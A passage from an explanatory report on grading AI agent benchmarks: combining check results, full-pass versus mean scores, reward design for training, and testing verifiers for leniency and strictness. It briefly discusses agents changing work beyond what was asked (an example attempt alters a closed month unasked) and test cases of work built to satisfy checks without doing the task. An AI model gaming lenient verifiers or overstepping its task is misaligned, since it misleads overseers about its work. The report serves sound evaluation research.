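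Designers who use rubrics object to what such a policy leaves out. Dücker and colleagues write that benchmarks with automatic checks "trade off verifiability against scope, open-endedness, and realism". They cite SWE-bench, WebArena and the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA as examples, but don't name Agents' Last Exam.

The objection about scope is weak against Agents' Last Exam, which has tasks from all 55 fields in its list. GDPval covers 16 of those fields and the Remote Labor Index covers 14, although the comparison favours Agents' Last Exam because Sun and colleagues drew up the list. The exam's tasks are also generally hard to fault for realism, because they come from projects that experts had already completed.

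The objection about openness is much stronger, as the benchmark's examples show. Sun and colleagues reject "Design an RPG game with monsters" because it has no objective target, and suggest reproducing an existing game with RPG Maker XP instead. The new task tests whether an agent can build maps, characters and events, but not whether it can invent a game, which was most of the original task.

The replacement task gives up originality, which makes the grading questions narrower, but it still relies on a model judge, so the grading isn't deterministic. Sun and colleagues call the task verifiable because a program can compare the two games' maps, characters and events after the same player actions. Yet their account of the scoring lists it under visual appearance, where a vision model answers questions about screenshots.

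A less obvious loss is in video editing, where the benchmark has little room for open-ended requests. Sun and colleagues reject applying a colour filter as a task, but only because it is too small. They prefer moving a running cheetah into another race video, which involves tracking the animal, cutting it out, placing it in the new scene and matching the colours. In a similar benchmark task, an agent has to replace the green screen behind a bird and match a reference image. One agent exported a plausible clip of a bird against the sky and scored zero because the clip didn't match. The zero is fair, since the agent had the reference image, but a client who had asked only for a bird against the sky might have accepted the clip.

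A rubric for the original game could require three kinds of monster, a working combat system and an ending the player can reach, but it couldn't easily capture whether anyone would want to keep playing. Rubrics also suit precision work poorly if the judge sees only text and images. The toolpath task gives most of its credit for surfaces within 0.3 mm of the reference, and a judge would probably miss a difference that small in a picture. A judge could measure it with geometry software, but then the software would be doing the grading.

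A judge model may change or be withdrawn, but a designer can manage this risk by fixing the judge's version and keeping an open model as a backup. Code checks can also stop working. In the browser tasks of the original OSWorld, changes to live websites broke 13 of 46 tasks, so the benchmark understated one leading agent's performance by 28 percentage points.

The worry about nearly correct work is more serious for some judgments than others. On the banking rubrics, Gandalf's error rate was more than three times as high for fonts, colours and layout as for numbers copied from a source. Judges therefore seem least reliable on some of the qualities for which code is least useful. *AgencyBench* uses rules where there is a clear right answer and a model for outputs such as the look of a game or web page. It reports a more favourable result, with a kappa of 0.93 between human and model scores.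 This suggests that a blanket ban on judges would be too strict. But it is easier to agree on clearly good and bad work than on two nearly equal designs, so the high agreement doesn't fully resolve Sun and colleagues' concern.

Epoch AI uses a similar admission rule in mathematics. *About FrontierMath* says that its collection of open problems includes only those whose solutions a program can verify, so that nobody has to read each AI-written proof. This is a sensible way to grade many attempts, but it leaves out problems whose solutions would be proofs in ordinary language.

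Excluding work that is hard to check is reasonable if the designers want a cheap, repeatable score and make clear what it covers. But Agents' Last Exam accepts or rejects whole tasks, even though some requirements within a task are easier to check than others. For the original game, code could test whether the program starts, whether monsters lose health when hit and whether the player can reach the end. A judge could check whether the artwork has a consistent style, and a few people could play the game and say whether they enjoyed it. If a benchmark drops the task because code can't measure enjoyment, it also can't test whether an agent can turn its own idea into a working game.

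## Combining several checks into one task result

The verifier returns nine results for each attempt at the invoice task, one for each requirement. The designer has to choose a rule for combining them, because a leaderboard needs one number and the finance department needs to know whether it can accept the work. Two reasonable rules can rank the same two attempts in opposite orders.

### Six combining rules

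Suppose the verifier runs k checks, and check i returns a result sᵢ between 0 and 1. The designer gives each check a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. The weighted mean is

M = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

| Rule | Task result | Assumption about trading one quality for another |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | M | Any quality can make up for any other, at a fixed rate |
| Gate, then score | M if the gate passes, 0 if it fails | Nothing makes up for failing the gate |
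| Cap | M normally, but no more than c after a serious violation | Other good work still counts, but only up to c |
| Product | s₁ × s₂ × … × sₖ | Good work makes up for weak work, but never for a zero |
| Every check must pass | 1 if every sᵢ reaches its threshold, otherwise 0 | No trading at all |
| Separate reporting | The list s₁, …, sₖ | The reader decides |

In a weighted mean, losing d on check i lowers the result as much as losing d × wᵢ/wⱼ on check j. If the state check has a weight of 0.20 and the tests have a weight of 0.25, damaging the database lowers the result as much as failing 80% of the tests, an equivalence few clients would accept.

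A gate sets the task score to zero if a particular check fails, so high scores on other checks can't make up for the failure. Claw-Eval's safety score and ToolSandbox's minefields both work this way. A cap is milder because it limits the task score after a failure but can leave it above zero.

When the check results are multiplied together, halving any one of them halves the total. The product also shrinks quickly as the designer adds checks, so five results of 0.9 give 0.59. A geometric mean, as in VeriBench's conjunctive score, takes the kth root of the product, where k is the number of checks, and brings this example back to 0.9.

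Requiring every check to pass matches how a client accepts or rejects work, but an error in any one check can then fail the whole task. Reporting each check separately avoids choosing a rule for combining them, but it ranks one attempt above another only if the first is at least as good on every check.

Designers can also nest these rules, as in JobBench's weighted chains.

### Two attempts at the invoice task

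Suppose the designer groups the nine results into five, one for each kind of check:

| Check | Weight | Attempt A | Attempt B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 0.15 | 1 | 1 |
| State | 0.20 | 0 | 1 |
| Tests | 0.25 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Proof | 0.20 | 1 | 0 |
| Rubric | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

In attempt A, the agent repairs the routine, proves it correct, fixes the March rows and writes a clear note, but it also recomputes February without being asked. In attempt B, the agent changes only the March rows, but its routine mishandles some credit notes, Lean rejects its proof, and its note is harder to follow.

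| Rule | Attempt A | Attempt B | Better attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 0.78 | 0.715 | A |
| Gate on state | 0 | 0.715 | B |
| Gate on proof | 0.78 | 0 | A |
| Cap of 0.75 after a state failure | 0.75 | 0.715 | A |
| Cap of 0.50 after a state failure | 0.50 | 0.715 | B |
| Product | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| Every check must pass | fail | fail | Neither |

Which attempt is better depends on facts that aren't in the results. If the company has already filed its February accounts, changing them is serious and a gate on state makes sense. But if someone can restore February from a backup in a minute, attempt A is nearly finished, and the restore would raise its weighted mean to 0.98, while attempt B still needs a correct routine and a proof.

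Using the state result in both the gate and the weighted mean slightly inflates attempt B's score. Every attempt that passes the gate has a state result of 1, so each automatically receives 0.20 in the mean. If the designer removes the state result from the mean and rescales the other weights, attempt B scores 0.515/0.80, or about 0.64.

### Gates and weights in Agents' Last Exam

Sun and colleagues let task authors combine results with a gate followed by a score, a weighted sum, an average of yes-or-no answers, or an average over pairs of matching files. They report that a gate followed by a score is the most common. They base this on a scan of the scoring programs, most of which can return zero in at least two places before they reach the graded part. The scan probably overstates how many tasks have a gate on the quality of the work, because most of these programs also return zero if one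 of the benchmark's own reference files is missing.

The machining task shows how a gate and weights work together. The agent plans the path of a cutting tool in PowerMill, a manufacturing program, for one of 18 workpieces. The verifier first uses PowerMill to check whether the tool would collide with anything or gouge the part. If it would, the task scores zero. Otherwise, the verifier simulates the cutting, samples 10,000 points on the surface, and measures how closely the result matches a hidden reference part:

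score = 0.70 × (share of points within 0.3 mm) + 0.30 × (share of points within 2.0 mm)

A point within 0.3 mm is also within 2.0 mm, so it counts in both shares and earns full credit. A point between the two limits earns 0.30, and a point further away earns nothing. If 90% of the points are within 0.3 mm and another 9% are within 2.0 mm, the score is 0.90 + 0.09 × 0.30, or 0.927.

The gate is sensible because a collision could ruin the part or the tool, even if the simulated shape looks good. But the weighted score, like other averages over a surface, would still be at least 0.99 for a part whose only fault is a misplaced bolt hole affecting 1% of the points.

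In the music transcription task, the agent has to deliver a printable score as a PDF, a MIDI file and a screenshot of the notation software. If any of them is missing, or the screenshot isn't valid, the gate sets the task's grade to zero. Otherwise, pitch and rhythm count for 30% each, dynamics for 20%, and instruments and page layout for 10% each.

Claude Opus 4.7, running in the Claude Code harness, attempted this task with a piece for 27 instruments. It exported the MIDI file, but Sun and colleagues couldn't confirm that it had produced the PDF or the screenshot, so it scored zero. The zero doesn't show whether the MIDI file was any good. Without the gate, a perfect MIDI file could presumably have earned 90% of the credit, everything except page layout. A missing PDF is a good reason to reject the work, since the task asks for a printable score. A zero for a missing screenshot is harder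 to justify, because a musician has no use for one.

The same agent scored higher on an animation task with a less complete result. It had to reproduce about 13.6 seconds of body movement but delivered about 4 seconds, and it reduced the movements to avoid distorting the figure. Both required files existed and contained animation, so the work passed the gates and scored 0.43. A client would probably reject the work from both tasks, and their scores differ so much mostly because of what the gates test.

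A task's description must also state clearly which rule applies. Sun and colleagues give the remade computer game as an example of averaging yes-or-no answers, but they also label the question about the game's software as a gate. An agent that met two other criteria but failed that one would score 0.67 if the answers were averaged and zero if the question were a gate.

### Full passes and mean scores

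The benchmark reports two overall results. The full-pass rate is the share of tasks that receive full credit, and the mean score is the average of all task scores, including partial credit. If p is the full-pass rate and m is the average credit on the remaining tasks, then

mean score = p + (1 − p)m

These are some of the June 2026 results on the public tasks:

| Harness and model | Full passes, all tasks | Mean score, 67 easier tasks | Mean score, 55 broad tasks | Mean score, 38 hardest tasks |
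|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 24.0% | 64.7% | 36.0% | 11.2% |
| ALE-Claw, GPT-5.5 | 23.0% | 67.4% | 41.1% | 12.8% |
| Claude Code, Fable 5 | 22.0% | 63.4% | 34.1% | 5.2% |
| Cursor, Opus 4.7 | 20.4% | 61.2% | 37.6% | 11.4% |

Codex had the highest full-pass rate, but ALE-Claw, a harness Sun and colleagues built, had a higher mean score in all three groups. Neither lead is conclusive, because one percentage point is about one and a half of the 152 distinct tasks, and Codex's mean scores varied by two or three points between runs.

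Mean scores are most useful when almost no agents pass. No configuration passed more than one of the 38 hardest tasks, so the number of full passes barely differed between them, but their mean scores ranged from zero to 12.8%.

Results have improved a great deal since June. In late November 2026, Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a leaderboard for a revised set of 122 public tasks, listed these results, among others. The last column is calculated with the formula above.

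| Model | Full passes | Mean score | Average credit on the other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% | 58% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 74.4% | 55% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 71.6% | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 73.1% | 53% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | 48.4% | 26% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash, in Codex | 29.5% | 58.9% | 42% |

Gemini 4 Carbon leads on both measures, but the two measures rank some of the other models differently. Opus 5.5 fully passed one more task than GPT-6 Astra but had a lower mean score. GPT-5.6 Sol also fully passed one more task than MiniMax M3.1 Flash, but its mean score was 10.5 points lower.

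GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax are about equally good for a company that will use only finished work. A company whose staff will complete unfinished work might prefer MiniMax. But partial credit doesn't measure how much work remains, as the part with the misplaced hole shows, so the company would need to check how long the corrections take.

Some of the improvement since June comes from the change of tasks. On Sun and colleagues' earlier set of 147 public tasks, Opus 5.5 had a full-pass rate of 38.2% and GPT-6 Astra had 34.2%. Their rates on the revised set are 5.2 and 8.4 percentage points higher. On the earlier set, Opus 5.5 ranked above GPT-6 Astra on mean score as well as full-pass rate.

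Full-pass rates and mean scores are easy to confuse. LLM Reference, a website that tracks results on Sun and colleagues' benchmark, lists both under "Score" and shows a rise of 32.6 points between 23 October and 18 November 2026. That is exactly the difference between 43.2%, which is close to Kimi 3.1 Pro's full-pass rate, and 75.8%, a mean score that Google reported for one of its own systems. The rise therefore seems to come from comparing one measure with the other.

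### Different mixtures in WorkBuddy Bench and Cowork-Gym

*Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* has a different way of producing a task's score in each of its four fields:

| Field | What the verifier uses | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Hidden tests | Test score |
| Web | Code for fixed constraints, language and vision models for content and appearance, and an agent that operates the finished page | Rubric score |
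| Office | Code for files, values, state and limits on what the agent may do, and a judge for yes-or-no criteria | Weighted mean of the two |
| Security | A scoring program, with no judge | Program's score |

For office tasks, let R be the score from the rule-based checks and J the judge's score. The task score is

S = αR + (1 − α)J

The designers set α in advance for each task. Suppose an agent earns R = 0.9 and J = 0.5. With α = 0.8, it scores 0.82, but with α = 0.3, the same work scores 0.62. The benchmark also reports R and J separately, so a reader who disagrees with α can recompute S with another value.

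The benchmark reports no average across the four fields, but its objection to mixing such different scores also applies to combining R and J. However, α makes explicit how much R and J each count in a particular task, while an average across fields would treat a point on a hidden test and a point on a web rubric as equal without any reason. Agents' Last Exam averages across very different methods, so its mean score is open to this criticism.

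Tasks can also differ in the score an agent gets for doing nothing. WorkBuddy Bench accepts a task only if a reference solution earns full credit and the untouched workspace scores at most 0.3, so an idle agent might earn up to 0.3 on some tasks. If the untouched workspace scores b, a designer can correct for this by rescaling the score S to (S − b)/(1 − b). With b = 0.3, a score of 0.65 becomes 0.5.

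*Cowork-Gym* combines checks at the level of individual requirements. It is mainly a source of training tasks, with 64,900 generated environments in 14 areas of work. An AI agent writes the verifier for each environment and gives each requirement a weight, scaled so the weights add up to 1. Every task must have at least three meaningful score components. Some constraints are red lines, and crossing one caps the task's score.

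In WorkBuddy Bench's office formula, a serious violation lowers R, but a high score from the judge can make up for some of the loss. Cowork-Gym instead caps the score, and good work elsewhere can't raise it above the cap. If changing a closed month were a red line with a cap of 0.50, attempt A would score 0.50 however clear its note was.

A designer can also record the type of grader for each criterion, as in COMPOSITE-STEM, a set of science and mathematics questions. Each criterion has its own weight and is graded by either an exact match or a language-model judge. For example, one 100-point question contains 20 statements about random walks (paths of random steps). For each statement, an exact match on "true" or "false" earns 3 points, and a judge can award another 2 for a sound reason.

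This record combines a weighted sum with the rule that every check must pass, because the pass mark for the question is also 100. Twelve of the statements are false, so an agent that answers "false" every time and gives no reasons earns 36 points but fails. The weights affect only the partial score, not whether an answer passes.

### Choosing the weights

The person who writes a task usually sets its weights. In Agents' Last Exam, experts set them and reviewers check them before the task enters the benchmark. Some weights look like rough guesses. One COMPOSITE-STEM question, about replacing a capacitor in an MRI coil, originally had a single criterion. The designers split it into three, worth 30, 35 and 35 points, which suggests they thought all three were about equally important.

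A designer can test the weights by asking the client to compare two attempts. With any weights, attempt A beats attempt B on the weighted mean only if

w(proof) + 0.1 × w(tests) + 0.2 × w(rubric) > w(state)

With the weights used here, the left side is 0.265 and the right side is 0.20. If the finance department prefers attempt B, these weights don't reflect what it wants. Moving 0.04 of the weight from proof to state reverses the order, giving attempt A 0.74 and attempt B 0.755. The designer shouldn't rely much on a ranking that such a small change can reverse.

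If the department says that nothing could make up for changing a closed month, the designer needs a gate rather than a larger weight. The designer learns more from several comparisons like this than from asking the client for percentages, because people can often say which piece of work they would accept even when they can't put numbers on their reasons.

A check's effect on the ranking depends on both its weight and how much scores on it differ. Matching has a weight of 0.15, but it can't separate attempts A and B because both have full marks on it. Similarly, a heavily weighted check that every agent passes raises all the scores equally and leaves the ranking unchanged.

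Weighting all criteria equally is also a choice, because topics with more criteria count for more. If a rubric has ten criteria about formatting and one about whether the ledger is right, averaging them gives formatting 91% of the score. Splitting one criterion into several can unintentionally increase a topic's weight. Scale AI has criticised graders in which many small checks dilute the effect of serious errors.

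### Counting one fact twice

Overlapping criteria can also distort the weights. Suppose attempt B had one wrong amount in the March rows. The match with the reference rows would fail. If the state check compared the whole database with an expected final state, it would fail too, so one wrong amount would lower the score by 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.35.

The designer can prevent this by leaving the March rows out of the state check, which then only tests whether anything else changed.

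The overlap between the tests and the proof is harder to remove. For some credit notes, Attempt B's routine produces shares that don't add up to the total. The attempt loses 0.025 on the tests for this, and another 0.20 because the fault makes a valid proof impossible. Dropping one of the checks would still be a mistake, because a routine can pass all the tests and have no proof. If the designer thinks 0.225 is too much to lose for this fault, it would be better to reduce the proof's weight.

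Some overlap is deliberate. The machining formula counts a point within 0.3 mm in both shares because greater precision deserves more credit. In the question about random walks, the judge accepts only reasons that support the right verdict, so an agent that chooses the wrong verdict loses all 5 points for that statement. This seems fair because a convincing argument for a false conclusion has little value.

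### Different rules for evaluation and training

A company that wants to know whether it can use an agent's work without correcting it should look at full passes. But rewarding only full passes can work poorly for training. Many training methods have the model attempt a task several times, then reinforce the attempts that scored higher than the others. If every attempt fails, they all receive zero and the model has nothing to learn from.

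If an agent has a 1% chance of fully passing a task and makes eight independent attempts, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. The other 92% of the time, all eight fail and the agent would learn nothing from them. A weighted mean of the checks would still give a higher score to an attempt with a correct routine than to one that did nothing.

But a weighted mean can also reinforce behaviour that the client would never accept. Attempt A changed February but still scores higher than attempt B, so training on this reward would favour A. A gate prevents this, but it gives the same score of zero to every attempt that changes other months. If nearly all attempts early in training do this, the agent can't learn from its better routines or clearer notes.

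A cap is a compromise, but it too can hide differences between attempts. With a cap of 0.50, attempts with weighted means of 0.55 and 0.95 get the same reward if both cross a red line. Multiplying the score by 0.5 after a violation would give them different rewards, 0.275 and 0.475, while still limiting both to at most 0.50.

In addition to the score, Cowork-Gym uses a filter to decide which recorded runs become training data. The filter checks each run's outcome and whether its log is complete and free of leaked private information. Training on data from these environments improved three Qwen models by an average of 4.1 to 8.7 points across six benchmarks. The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the cap, so these gains aren't evidence that a cap works better than a gate.

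A designer can also store the separate results and apply a different rule for each purpose. For example, the system in *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) builds its own checks for a task, with pass-or-fail tests for what the work must get right and three-level rubrics for its quality. One test might recompute the completion rate in a weekly report and find that it should be 78%, not 92%. The system sends failed checks back to the agent for revision and also uses the checks to decide which version to deliver.

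Another version can replace the agent's ordinary attempt only if a panel of model judges ranks it higher and it passes every test that the ordinary attempt passes. Under this rule, neither invoice attempt could replace the other, because attempt A would fail the state check that attempt B passes, and attempt B would fail the proof check that attempt A passes. The rule protects against new faults, but it can block a much better version because of one minor failure.

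Feng and colleagues also distinguish a failed check from one that couldn't reach a verdict, for example because it couldn't read a file. To compare their checks with a benchmark's grader, they use the share of resolved criteria that pass. If six criteria pass, two fail and two are unresolved, the score is 6/8, or 0.75, whereas counting the unresolved criteria as failures would give 0.60. Excluding unresolved criteria is fairer when the check is at fault, but in training it could reward an agent for delivering a file that the verifier can't open.

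The system raised the share of tasks that agents passed in all three runs from 45.0% to 54.0% on WorkBuddy Bench's 50 office tasks, and from 78.4% to 83.7% on tasks from Claw-Eval. But it makes many more model calls than a single run, and Feng and colleagues didn't compare it with another method on the same budget, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempts.

The checks change only between rounds, not while the agent is revising its work. Otherwise, a higher score might only mean that the checks had become easier. The results weren't used to train a model, which would have required a rule for turning the list of results into a single reward.

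## Testing the verifiers themselves

Every combining rule relies on the results of the checks, but the checks can be wrong. Designers usually start by running the reference solution through the verifier and confirming that it gets full credit. This catches a verifier that crashes, opens the wrong file or expects the wrong total. It can't catch one that is too lenient, because a verifier that accepts everything also accepts the reference. It also misses a verifier that rejects every correct solution except exact copies of the reference.

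### What a test set needs

To find these faults, the designer needs deliverables whose correct grades are already known. For *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 4,993 such cases covering 222 tasks and labelled each one from the task's requirements before running any verifier on it. The table splits their cases into five groups and adds examples from the invoice task.

| Kind of case | Correct grade | Cases | Example |
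|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | pass | 222 | The designer's own routine, ledger rows, proof and note |
| Valid variant | pass | 1,344 | A routine that computes the same shares by another method |
| Ordinary error | fail | 1,408 | One March row is a cent off, or a February row changed too |
| Incomplete work | fail | 1,221 | A repaired routine and an untouched ledger |
| Attempt to get credit without doing the task | fail | 798 | Work made to satisfy the checks while the ledger stays wrong |

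To write valid variants, the designer can list what the instructions leave open, such as the wording of the note or the order of the rows, and change one of these at a time. It also helps to break only one requirement in each wrong case. If the verifier rejects a deliverable with ten faults, the designer can't tell which ones it caught.

Agents' real attempts are also useful for testing verifiers, because designers don't foresee everything agents do. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) describes an automated audit that first reads a benchmark's instructions, reference and grading code, and then examines programs that agents wrote. Some faults appear only in the second stage. For example, a tolerance may look reasonable until the verifier rejects a correct output for being in a different order.

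The test set itself can also be wrong. *Veritas*, which presents a system for writing verifiers automatically, compares its verifiers' verdicts with those of benchmarks' official verifiers. Before trusting an official verdict, the researchers put the task through up to five gates:

1. The official verifier accepts the reference solution.
2. It accepts some of the test cases and rejects others.
3. If someone deletes one check from the verifier, at least one case exposes the deletion.
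4. A person investigates every case whose verdict differs from the intended one and decides whether the case or the verifier is at fault.
5. Three repeated runs give the same verdicts.

The third gate is a form of mutation testing that tests the test set. Suppose the designer of the invoice task deletes the check that no other month changed, and every case still gets the same grade. Then the set has no case whose only fault is a change to another month, so it can't show whether that check works.

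The researchers applied all five gates to two of their four main benchmarks, τ²-bench and SWE-bench Verified, but only the first, second and fourth to Terminal-Bench and TB-Science. They acknowledge that passing the gates doesn't guarantee a correct verdict on every possible agent attempt. Such screening still finds serious faults. Yin and colleagues used a similar set of six checks and excluded 45 of their original 267 tasks, 35 of them because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

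### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

The designer can then compare the verifier's verdicts with the correct grades, using the same kappa that Dücker and colleagues used to compare their two bankers. If the verifier passes a share p_V of the cases and a share p_L deserve to pass, the agreement expected by chance is

pₑ = p_V × p_L + (1 − p_V)(1 − p_L).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative for anything worse.

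Suppose people and a verifier grade 100 attempts at the invoice task:

| | People accept | People reject |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier accepts | 12 | 4 |
| Verifier rejects | 8 | 76 |

The verifier and people agree on 88 of 100 attempts, so the observed agreement is 0.88. The verifier passes 16 and people pass 20, so the agreement expected by chance is pₑ = 0.16 × 0.20 + 0.84 × 0.80 = 0.704, and κ = (0.88 − 0.704) / (1 − 0.704), or about 0.59. A verifier that rejected everything would be 80% accurate but have a kappa of zero.

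Kappa also depends on how good the agents are. This verifier rejects 40% of right attempts and accepts 5% of wrong ones. If better agents got 80 of the 100 attempts right and these error rates stayed the same, kappa would fall to about 0.35. The designer should therefore report the two error rates as well.

There is no agreed standard for a good kappa. One common scale calls values from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* describes a stricter scale by McHugh, which calls 0.60–0.79 moderate and 0.40–0.59 weak. McHugh's reason is that 61% agreement would mean an error rate of about 40%, but kappa isn't a percentage of agreement. In the example, kappa is 0.59 when agreement is 88%. It is more useful to compare a verifier's kappa with the kappa between people grading the same work, which was only 0.53–0.57 for the web tasks that Rosset and colleagues studied.

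A designer can also use kappa to guide improvements. Rosset and colleagues' expert ran 32 experiments over three weeks and reached a kappa of about 0.7. A coding agent given the same design principles, but none of the expert's prompts, levelled off at about 0.55 after roughly a day. The agent had to undo any change that raised the rate of false passes, and another agent checked that it hadn't copied test examples into the prompts. Such precautions matter because repeated tuning on the same 140 runs can fit the verifier to their peculiarities. The finished verifier's kappa was 0.58 on 106 runs labelled by other people, compared with 0.64 on the 140 used for tuning, though the two sets also differ in other ways.

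### Verifiers that accept wrong work

The clearest evidence against relying on the reference solution alone comes from Scale AI, a company that prepares training data for AI developers. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma and colleagues, September 2026) covers 603 verifiers that coding models wrote for the company. All 603 gave their reference solutions full marks.

The team then took 38 office tasks in fields such as finance, law and engineering, and corrupted the most important number in each deliverable. None of the 38 verifiers failed its corrupted document. Twenty-five missed the error and gave full marks. The other 13 detected it, but they averaged it with many other items, so the total score fell by only 0.4% to 10.7%.

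The 13 verifiers checked the right number but gave it too little weight, so a gate on that number would fix them. A gate wouldn't help the other 25, which need a new or better check. The count of zero also depends on how Scale defines failing a document, since all 13 would have rejected their documents if every check had to pass.

The test is small, with one corruption per task, and Shi and colleagues don't explain how they chose the 38 tasks. Still, if the tasks are typical, zero in 38 suggests that fewer than about 8% of such verifiers would fail a document with this kind of error.

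Scale has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells data to AI developers, and Meta took a 49% stake in it in June 2025, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025). The study uses Scale's training dataset and recommends Scale's method of building verifiers, so the company benefits if developers come to distrust other graders. But the 603 verifiers were also Scale's, which makes the corruption result more credible than criticism of another company's product would be.

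Its criticism of OSWorld 2.0 is weaker because it gives only two examples. In one task, an agent reads emails, finds an approval letter and compiles a checklist across ten files, but the verifier makes a single all-or-nothing comparison. A leading model scored 0 and two weaker models scored 1. In the other, an agent that schedules a meeting a few minutes off scores 0, the same as one that does nothing. These may be real faults, but such all-or-nothing scoring can't be typical of a benchmark that averages 27 checkpoints per task.

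Shi and colleagues also gave their language-model judge three identical copies of one output, and it scored them 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. A programmatic verifier gave all three copies the same score. But a verifier can give consistent scores and still be wrong. The 25 verifiers that missed the corrupted number would presumably miss it every time.

In another test, the judge gave a perfect financial memo only 0.5. The software that prepared the memo for the judge had extracted the text and tables but left out the charts. The judge's output stated that it couldn't verify the charts, yet it passed the items about them. Shi and colleagues don't explain on which items the memo lost marks. After they added a vision model to read the charts, the memo scored 0.98. The new version also detected a chart in which a model had drawn a loss as a gain, and lowered that deliverable's score to 0.35.

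The programmatic verifiers agreed with the judge on 99.5% of the items the judge had passed. This is weak evidence that they are accurate, because a verifier that passed everything would have scored 100%. A fair comparison would also include the items the judge had failed.

Official benchmark verifiers have similar weaknesses. The researchers behind *Veritas* audited six benchmarks and counted only the defects that they could demonstrate by running a test case. Their largest counts were:

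| Benchmark | Tasks audited | Confirmed result |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 tasks accept wrong work or reject correct work |
| τ²-bench | 146 | 33 accept work with a small error, and 24 more can't tell doing nothing from success in the database |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 give full marks to a reference patch with one part removed |
| MCP-Atlas | 500 | 72 get different verdicts on identical input, and 47 reject a correct paraphrase |

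Most of the suspected faults in Agents' Last Exam made its verifiers too lenient. For example, one verifier for a data pipeline compared totals but didn't check which customer each transaction belonged to. An AI agent proposed 723 faults in the benchmark, and 158 remained after a second agent reviewed them. The researchers ran counterexamples for 70 of these and confirmed 36. Most of the other tests were inconclusive because the reference solution didn't earn full marks in the researchers' environment. Reading the grading code is therefore a good way to find possible faults but not to prove them.

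*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), the largest automated audit, covered 168 benchmarks and found critical issues in more than a quarter of the tasks. That share includes tasks with ambiguous instructions or conflicts in the environment, so it isn't an error rate for verifiers either.

### Verifiers that reject correct work

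*VerifierBench* tests models on writing verifiers rather than on doing the tasks themselves. Its 222 tasks come from six existing benchmarks: 95 involve tool calls, 80 the state of a system and 47 code. For each task, a model gets the same instructions and environment as an agent doing the work, but not the reference or the test cases. It writes a program that must return pass or fail for any attempt. Yin and colleagues then run the program on the hidden test cases.

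All 19 models were better at rejecting invalid work than at accepting valid work. The combined score is the percentage of invalid work rejected plus the percentage of valid work accepted, minus 100, so a verifier that always gives the same verdict scores zero.

| Model | Valid work accepted | Invalid work rejected | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% | 54.0 |
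| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.8% | 96.0% | 52.9 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

On average, the models' verifiers accepted 79.2% of valid tool calls, but only 40.2% of valid code changes and 27.7% of valid work in the state tasks. Scores also depended on the harness, and Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code had the highest combined score of any configuration, 66.2. More reasoning effort hardly changed GPT-6 Astra's total.

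In the records of nine models, verifiers that rejected every case for their task caused between 87.9% and 96.0% of the false fails. For example, in one banking task the agent may look up a customer's past disputes. GPT-6 Astra wrote a verifier with a list of permitted tools but left this harmless query off the list. The verifier treated the query as an unauthorised change and rejected all nine correct cases.

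Yin and colleagues studied 16 faulty verifiers to see why the models that wrote them had missed the faults in testing. In eight cases, the model had tested the verifier only on solutions that the mistaken check happened to accept. In the other eight, no correct solution had ever passed, but the model submitted the verifier anyway. The 16 were chosen to explain failures, so the even split doesn't show how common each cause is.

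*Veritas* tries to prevent such mistakes by giving a coding agent a list of the evidence available to the verifier, a library of professional rules, and nine principles for writing checks. The library can supply facts that the task doesn't state. In one airline task, a verifier written without this help rejected a correct booking because its author didn't know that a silver member gets a free bag.

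The researchers compared this system with seven ordinary coding harnesses, all using the model GLM-5.2. They measured kappa against the official verdicts and counted any missing verdict as wrong.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Kappa, Veritas | Kappa, best ordinary harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 58 | 0.787 | 0.726 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 | 0.720 | 0.693 |
| TB-Science | 39 | 0.548 | 0.474 |
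| Terminal-Bench | 33 | 0.465 | 0.387 |

Veritas leads on all four, but each result comes from a single run. Two runs of ordinary Claude Code on τ²-bench differed by 0.083, which is more than Veritas's lead there.

Veritas's remaining errors are mostly false fails. On Terminal-Bench, its verifiers rejected 97% of untouched environments and 89% of cut or corrupted solutions, but accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. Missing verdicts explain little of this, since only 7 of the 189 cases had no verdict. A small part of the disagreement with the official verifiers may not reflect errors by Veritas, because a generated verifier is marked wrong even when it catches something the official one misses.

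### Why the studies disagree

Scale's verifiers were too lenient and those in *VerifierBench* and *Veritas* were too strict, but the studies tested different things. All of Scale's verifiers had already accepted their references. The models never saw the references in the other two studies, which also kept verifiers that rejected them.

In one set of runs, 75 of GPT-6 Astra's 222 verifiers rejected every case. On average, the 222 verifiers accepted 64.0% of valid work and rejected 95.0% of invalid work, but the 75 pulled the first figure down and pushed the second up. The other 147 accepted about 97% of valid work and rejected about 92% of invalid work, so they were more often too lenient than too strict. Running the reference would have caught all 75, although it is a weak test of a finished verifier.

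The test cases differed too. Scale's study doesn't mention any valid variants, so it couldn't have found verifiers that were too strict. Its wrong documents were perfect except for one number, which makes them harder to reject than an untouched environment. Scale's verifiers also average many items, so one error can change the score very little, while those in the other two studies return only a pass or a fail. Official verifiers fit the same pattern. Benchmark designers normally confirm that the reference passes, and the faults *Veritas* reports in these verifiers are mainly excess leniency.

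### How small errors accumulate

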